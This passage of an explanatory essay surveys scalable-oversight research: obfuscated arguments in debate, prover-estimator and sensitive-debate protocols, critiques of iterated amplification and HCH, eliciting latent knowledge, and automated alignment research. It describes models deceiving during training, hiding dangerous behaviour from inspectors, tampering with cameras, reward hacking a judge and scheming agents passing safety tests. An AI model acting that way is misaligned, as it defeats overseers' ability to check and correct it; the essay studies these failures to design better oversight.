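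Small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a system can finish. Without voting, a system with a 0.1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing 693 steps; at 0.01%, the figure is about 6,900. But a model that writes a long solution in one go becomes less reliable as its earlier text builds up. In the Hanoi experiment, which used separate calls, the error rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks.

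*LEAD* (2026) examines the same kind of isolated step on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places. Each call receives only the current state, so clutter from earlier steps can't affect it, but it also has no history that could reveal an earlier mistake. If one call returns a wrong position, the next call starts from it. This is the "no-recovery bottleneck" in the paper's subtitle. Voting can stop a wrong position from being passed on, but can't correct it afterwards.

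### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Votes and repeated checks are designed for accidental errors. A system that earns rewards by persuading a judge may also learn to produce arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that this happened when people tested debate, in which two sides argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could say which step was wrong. The researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

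Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 0.01% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500,000 for an even chance. If 1% of the steps were false, 100 checks would find at least one error 63% of the time. Random checking therefore works well for arguments that fail only when they contain many errors, but very badly when a single error can ruin the argument.

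Such an argument is surprisingly easy to build. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks some other claim, A, that neither side can settle and that seems about 50% likely. The debater then asserts two things:

- A is true;
- if A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these statements is false, but no one can tell which without settling A. The debater can defend each statement in the same way, using another unsettled claim. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 statements, only one of which is false.

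Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is easy to prove composite (not prime) but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number in the middle of the plausible range for a factor and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below that number and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could say which would be part of the way to factoring RSA-2048.

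The researchers don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor means very little. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. One honest argument had about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out. The biggest disagreement over any of its final statements was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

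An honest debater with a long argument therefore also has trouble convincing the judge. The opponent can say that there is probably a mistake somewhere without knowing where, and the judge will hear much the same exchange as in the dishonest case. One reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is of this kind. The reply was that an expert may recognise a bad approach only because it feels messy after years of working on similar problems, and may be unable to justify that feeling to a judge step by step.

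Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem when a split includes questions that X can't answer. Suppose H tests whether a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asking a copy of X whether each range contains a factor. If the number has two prime factors and X always says no, X is right about at least 998 of the ranges, but H wrongly concludes that the number is prime. A split into questions that X can answer would produce a similar-looking set of confident replies, and H might have to work through the whole tree of questions to tell the difference.

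### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover splits the main claim into subclaims that would support it.
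2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

At each level, the prover gains points for correctly predicting which way the estimator's probability will move after the split, and loses points for a wrong prediction. The person's judgment determines whether the last prediction was correct.

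Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can report that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points once, for an average of zero. In ordinary debate, the opponent would have to guess which subclaim is false and would have a 10% chance of being right.

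Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit its average winnings in this way, using computation comparable to the prover's. But the estimator's computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so going from three subclaims to ten makes it about seven million times larger. The protocol therefore needs many small splits instead of a few wide ones.

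An honest prover can win only if it has an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Suppose each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if the combined answer is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors coincide, so a low ρ means the argument is robust.

| How the sub-answers support the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|
| All 100 of them must be true | 100 |
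| A majority of 99 studies must support it, and 50 do | 50 |
| A majority of many studies must support it, and two-thirds do | 4 |

In the last row, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those that support the conclusion, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the first row, a dishonest estimator could deny the conclusion completely by misstating each probability by one percentage point. The honest prover would get very little reward for pointing out any one of these errors.

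If an honest prover has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer. It can still guard against false answers without stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a true answer safer than accepting a false one, and think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments being exactly right.

By this standard, OpenAI's example of network security is a hard case. A network is secure only if every way in is closed, so missing one weakness can overturn the conclusion that it is secure, unless the network has several layers of defence. Comparing two transit designs is easier if one is much cheaper and serves many more people, because a few wrong estimates won't change the choice, though they can if the designs are close.

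An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found and corrected the error.

### How much checking is unavoidable

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). One debater splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. The other debater can win immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, so it never has to know which answer is false. The debate then continues on that subclaim.

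If the main answer is wrong, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another wrong answer, so a debate with d levels exposes a mistake with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With five levels of splits into 99 subclaims and a ρ of 4 at each level, there are about 9.5 billion questions at the bottom, but repeating the debate about 3,100 times would catch a wrong answer 95% of the time. This guarantee holds for every individual question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions.

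Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a person's judgment is to ask for it, since the number of judgments must then grow roughly as ρ^d. In the tree of 243 questions, all three answers are necessary at every level, so ρ is 3 and ρ^d is 3^5, or 243. To be right at least 90% of the time, a checker needs at least 195 of the 243 judgments. Debaters who can predict what a person would say, or who know something else about how people judge, might need fewer.

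### Training models to debate

The theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, as the prover and the estimator. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Training for up to 100 rounds consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. Instead, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour.

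Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what a model can learn through gradual training, and argue that the small scale doesn't fully explain it. The experiment can't settle that, because the estimator was a weak model that sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. The training also departed from the original protocol, which uses outside judgment only at the bottom level, by scoring the estimator against the larger models' verdicts on its subclaims.

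*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares training language models through debate with training a single model directly on a judge's scores. Both methods used mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Under direct training, the scores kept rising, but the model's true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate reduced this problem. The experiment used ordinary debate instead of the prover-estimator rules, and the researchers could detect the fall in accuracy only because they had the correct answers.

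## Whether the result is what the person wanted

If people find useful splits, the parts fit back together and errors stay small, the system gives whatever answer the tree of questions leads to. The person who asked might still not endorse that answer.

A health department that can afford one new clinic could build it in a town, where many people would use it, or in a remote valley, where a few people now travel for hours to see a doctor. No formula gives the right site. An answer is good only if it reflects what the people responsible care about.

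### A person's judgment at every join

The reason to expect a good answer is that a person took, or would take, every step in the tree. H decides what to ask about the two sites, reads the replies and weighs a small benefit to many people against a large benefit to a few. Further down the tree, a copy of H decides how much to trust a survey of patients. Nobody has to write down the values behind these decisions, because each person applies them when combining answers.

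Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the method's most thorough critics, accepted part of this argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* sets out objections he wrote in March 2018, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a person would be as well-meaning as that person. The same isn't true of a system trained to maximise the person's approval, which may find ways of winning approval that the person would reject if they understood them.

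Even perfect imitation is limited by the process it imitates. Yudkowsky imagined a Go-playing network that finds slightly better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. A second network could learn to reach the first one's later conclusions immediately. This would save time but couldn't improve play beyond that point, because nothing outside the network shows whether its moves are winning. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually.

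The method aims at what the person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. Yudkowsky was happy to trust a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as he understood the proposal, each simulated person would work for at most a day, because month-long sessions would yield too few training examples. He doubted that a vast number of people who each arrive knowing nothing about the project and leave the same day would judge as well.

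### A tree of well-meaning people

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. With enough rules, the person can produce fluent Chinese replies without understanding them. If a reply contains a dinner order, the person's taste in food has no effect on it. Similarly, good people who each carry out one step of a calculation can't make its result good if none of them understands the calculation. Letting them change a step wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know which step to change.

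Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Suppose everyone in the tree starts the day knowing arithmetic and can get no further than algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky couldn't see how they would invent such a method unless they were blindly following rules that amounted to running a much more intelligent program. The work might then get done, but that program would determine its purpose.

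Christiano replied that a system becomes dangerous when some process within it optimises for something nobody wanted. He planned to start with weak systems that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He said he had never argued that good parts make a good whole, and he agreed that well-meaning people could together carry out harmful optimisation. He also agreed that amplification would fail if this were the only way to make the tree more capable.

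Much of the objection therefore depends on whether people can divide advanced work into steps whose purpose they understand. If they can make progress only by following rules they don't understand, their values can't influence the work. Christiano hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then running the experiment. Ought's experiments with relays and question trees come closest to such a test, but they measured whether groups reached the right answer, not whether the participants' values would have shaped more advanced work.

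A tree can also go wrong without any hidden program. Suppose the health department wants residents to be healthier. One person decides that more appointments would help and asks another how to increase their number. The second person, who doesn't know the larger aim, suggests splitting each half-hour visit into two 15-minute visits. This doubles the number of appointments without improving anyone's health.

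The second person would probably have objected if the question had explained what the appointments were for. H can include the purpose in each subquestion. The revised method, which stated the overall objective among other changes, did better at detecting sabotage by AI agents. Including the purpose becomes harder further down the tree, where a full explanation could take longer to read than the subquestion takes to answer.

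### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth described how a tree of people answering subquestions could go wrong even if everyone in it understood the purpose. Someone far down ignores their question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and adds an argument. If the argument is gripping enough, the reader passes it up, and so does the next one. People who receive several such messages choose which to pass on, and they tend to choose the most persuasive.

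A calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose each person asks ten others, and the tree has six levels below the top, so a million people work at the lowest level. If one in a thousand of them sends a message of this kind, there are 1,000 messages. Of these, 990 are feeble, and each reader passes them on one time in ten. The other ten are gripping, and each reader passes them on nine times in ten. Five readers must pass a message on before it reaches the top.

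| | Feeble messages | Gripping messages |
|---|---|---|
| Number sent from the lowest level | 990 | 10 |
| Chance that one reaches the top | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
| Average number that reach the top | 0.01 | 5.9 |

Gripping messages make up 1% of those sent but more than 99% of those that arrive. The calculation doesn't depend on whether they are true. This can happen without anyone in the tree intending harm, and a larger tree has more messages to select from.

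Dai doubted that the selection pressures in human institutions would also appear in HCH, and had asked Wentworth for an example like this. Dai's later replies didn't directly address the persuasive message, but Dai still wasn't convinced that a tree of copies would share the problems of real organisations.

HCH has unlimited free labour, so it could certainly do a lot of checking. Another participant suggested that 90% or even 99% of the tree's work could go into designing good procedures, monitoring and training in clear thinking, which would be far too expensive for a company. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this work itself, and that this work seemed about as difficult as the problem the tree was meant to solve.

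The calculation gives some support to both sides. If readers learn to reject anything that doesn't answer their question, and pass on gripping messages only three times in ten, an average of 0.02 reach the top instead of 5.9. So a modest improvement in each reader's discipline has a large effect. But readers would have to resist the most persuasive messages a million people can produce, and nobody has measured how well people do that. Wentworth thought copies of himself might manage, since they would be watching for the problem, but he wasn't confident, and he was more pessimistic about most other people. He would have been much more optimistic if the people in the tree could run experiments, because the result of an experiment doesn't depend on how well anyone argues.

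Christiano's proposed defence, security amplification, limits how much any one person reads. It relies on the hope that any input that could corrupt a careful reader is too complicated to fit into a short message. But the less each person reads, the less they can understand about what their work is for, which brings the tree closer to Searle's room.

### When the learner takes another route

Even if the tree gives only good answers, X may not be good. Christiano and colleagues expect that X may reach the composite's answers by a completely different procedure, so X's reasons for an answer may differ from H's.

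Suppose H compares sites for clinics by weighing journey times, rates of illness and local incomes. In nearly all of the training examples, the site H prefers also has the lowest cost per patient, so X could learn to pick the cheaper site. If this shortcut gives the same answer as H on 99% of the training questions, learning H's actual reasons would barely improve X's accuracy in training. The developers then use X to choose which of several existing clinics to close. X recommends closing the remote ones because they cost the most per patient, although H would have kept them open.

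Hubinger separates two questions that this example combines. Outer alignment is whether a model that did perfectly on the training objective would be trying to do what people want. For a learner that imitates the composite, the perfect model is HCH, so outer alignment depends on whether HCH is well-meaning. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that actually pursues that objective. The shortcut about cost is an inner alignment failure, and improving H's judgment or the way H splits tasks would not necessarily remove it.

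Hubinger worries most about deception, in which a model with some other aim behaves well during training because it expects this to serve that aim. Its answers would match the composite's, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the deception. Hubinger considers adding regular inspections, in which H, helped by an earlier version of the model, looks for dangerous behaviour using adversarial tests and tools for examining the model's internal workings. The inspectors are always at least as capable as the system the model learned to imitate. But the model may become more capable than that system by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and the method is only practical if it finds one. Even a more capable inspector may miss dangerous behaviour if hiding it is easier than finding it.

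Inspectors could check for a simpler property that rules out deception instead of searching for deception directly. Hubinger suggests myopia, which here means that a model chooses each answer only by how close it is to a fixed standard, such as what HCH would say, and not by its effects. A model without this property might give H simpler and less useful answers because they make H's next response easier to predict.

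Developers could train the model to pass the inspections as well as to imitate the composite. This might steer it away from deception before any appears. But it might instead teach the model to make its internal workings look harmless to the inspectors, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

Yudkowsky raised a related problem about imperfect imitation. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would write programs without hidden extras. An imperfect imitation would probably still be safe if it were just like the programmer but slightly less intelligent. If it merely seemed the same to a human observer, however, its programs could include any extra that the observer couldn't detect.

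Finding rare departures by comparing an imitator with the real person also takes many samples. Suppose an imitator behaves exactly like the person except that, one time in a million, it substitutes a message designed to corrupt the result. Each sample of the person's real behaviour is only very slightly more probable under an honest imitator than under this one. Yudkowsky calculates that a million samples shift the odds against the bad imitator by a factor of about 2.7, and that reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. If each sample is a day of someone's thinking, that is more than 19,000 years of work.

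Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a cleverer technique would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad imitator. But he had never expected perfect imitation to solve the problem. He was counting on a more capable overseer with access to the weaker system's internal workings, and on ways to find the situations in which a system is most likely to behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and said that proving either one impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed.

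### What the questions never draw out

A model may also contain information that would change H's mind but that H cannot extract. In 2020 Christiano called such information inaccessible. He counted information as accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things people can check will also report it correctly.

Suppose Alice, the person in his example, is a patient at the new clinic, and a model has learned to predict what she will say in a satisfaction survey. To predict well, it may need to internally represent what she really thinks, including that she dislikes the clinic but doesn't want to offend her doctor. Developers can check what she says but not what she thinks.

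They could train the model to describe her thoughts, and reward descriptions that are plausible and consistent with everything they can check. At least two policies would do well under this training:

- translate the internal representation of Alice's thoughts into words;
- work out which description the trainers will find most believable, and give that.

The second policy scores at least as well as the first, and better whenever the truth sounds slightly wrong to the trainers. It may also be easier to learn, because the model can already predict what people will believe but would have to learn to translate its representation of Alice's thoughts. So Christiano saw no obvious way to ensure that training produces the first policy.

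Splitting the question helps up to a point. H could ask whether Alice hesitated before answering, whether she came back, and whether she recommended the clinic to her family. But the model's prediction may rest on thousands of faint patterns that no person would recognise as evidence. Christiano compares this to someone's intuition that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. They may be able to justify the intuition only by saying that it developed over a long time and has usually been right. If H asks only for reasons a person can follow, the composite's answer will leave out whatever can't be explained that way, and X will learn to give the same answer.

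*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more dangerous case. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner picks the actions with the best-looking predicted future. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The prediction model contains the information that the cameras are no longer reliable, but the people who approve the plan see only the pictures.

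Inaccessible information matters here because most people care about things they can't check. The health department wants Alice to be well cared for, and her survey answers are only evidence of that. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on an easily measured quantity. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

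He concluded that amplification and debate probably couldn't be a complete solution for increasingly capable systems, because a model would eventually contain important information that neither method could bring out. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy available, since it can close other gaps between people and models, such as differences in speed and experience. One reader was less worried, because people's reasoning seems to stay sound when they think for longer about matters they can't check. This reader thought the same was reasonably likely to be true of AI systems, in which case the danger would lie mainly in their goals. Nobody knows how far to trust either people's or AI systems' reasoning on questions whose answers are never learned.

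### Whose goal a model's split expresses

If X takes over choosing the subquestions, it also determines part of the goal. Two ways of splitting the question of which clinic to choose show how much this can matter.

| | Clinic in the town | Clinic in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a year, one visit each | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| Travelling time saved per visit | 20 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Total time saved a year | 4,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
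| Longest journey that any resident still has | 150 minutes | 45 minutes |

In the first split, the parts are how many people would use each clinic and how much time each visit would save. Multiplying them gives 4,000 hours saved for the town and 3,000 for the valley, so this split favours the town. In the second split, the parts are who has the worst journey now and how long that journey would be after each clinic opened. This split favours the valley, because a clinic there would cut the longest journey to 45 minutes.

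Every answer in both splits is correct, and nothing was left out through carelessness, since each split is complete by its own standard. The first counts an hour saved as equally valuable whoever saves it, while the second gives priority to whoever is worst off. People have argued about that choice for centuries, but neither split includes a question about it. Someone who received only the subquestion about patient numbers would have no opportunity to object to the choice made.

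If H chooses the split, the result expresses H's view of fairness, even if H has never put it into words. If a model has learned to split questions by imitating H, the result expresses H's view to the extent that the imitation is good. But if developers train a model on outcomes and reward it when residents' total travel time falls, the model learns to use the first split, because that split leads to the higher reward here. H can still answer every subquestion and write the final recommendation, but the goal now comes from the developers' measure. Goodhart's law applies to that measure, and its effects are harder to notice because a person took part at every stage.

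A bad split matters much less when something other than the split determines the goal. The Claude agents that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem chose most of their own splits, but they couldn't change which theorem they were proving, so a bad split could only waste effort.

A model can also influence the goal if training rewards it for H's approval instead of for matching H's answers. Hubinger points out that the ideal result of such training is generally a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than HCH. Each model tries to win the approval of a person who is consulting other models of the same kind. The models may offer ideas that no person would have had, which could make the tree more capable than HCH, but they may also offer ideas that merely sound good. People will notice if such ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, as a badly placed clinic might,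 approval can look like the better training signal for a long time.

Hubinger mentions one way to get back to HCH, in which H writes an answer first and then approves of the model's answer according to how close it is. This protects H's values but loses any ideas H wouldn't have had. A less restrictive precaution is to have the model propose several splits and show H where they lead to different answers. In the clinic example, H would learn that the choice is between saving the most total time and shortening the longest remaining journey. But this works only if at least one proposed split reflects the value that the others leave out.

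### Judgments with no outcome to check

The health department will at least learn eventually how many people use its clinic. The answers to some research questions can't be corrected this way, because they determine whether to take a step that nobody can safely test first.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a case of this kind. It considers the plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make later, more capable agents safe. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is too optimistic, people may find out only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

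They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They are concerned with honest mistakes on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much a laboratory experiment reveals about a much more capable system. Physicists made this kind of mistake in the 19th century, when they widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but a safety assessment has to be right the first time.

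Splitting such a task produces many subtasks that are easy to check, such as whether a program ran correctly, but others still require judgment. One example is deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to an agent that developers hope is well behaved. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong decision could invalidate every conclusion that relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues note that the proposals for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. Splitting is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard how often this is true in safety research as an open question.

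Combining the judgments is harder still, because each one is a probability and the probabilities are related in ways that may not be visible. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how such agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the chance that the agent is scheming starts at 50%. A safe agent always passes the test in each paper, while a scheming agent passes only a third of the time. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to

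(1/3)^10 / (1 + (1/3)^10) ≈ 0.002%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test too. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 9%, more than 5,000 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Each judgment that reached the top of the tree could be sound, given the theory, and the mistake would lie entirely in how someone combined them.

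In real research, the shared weakness may be much harder to see than a common theory. Copies of one agent have the same training, and human reviewers share biases. Three papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them do. Many results could also fail together if they all assumed that the next agent would lack an ability it turns out to have. A reviewer could avoid some of this by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever selected them.

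Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of splitting tasks don't handle such connections satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses them by requiring joint probabilities, but the estimator still has to find the connections.

They also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later research might depend on concepts that people can't follow.

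Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on questions that specialists can judge but other people can't. The specialists' verdicts would show whether a method had helped non-specialists reach the right conclusion, including on questions where the evidence is connected in complicated ways. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, small enough for people to examine closely. Another agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The condensed version would score higher the better those predictions were.
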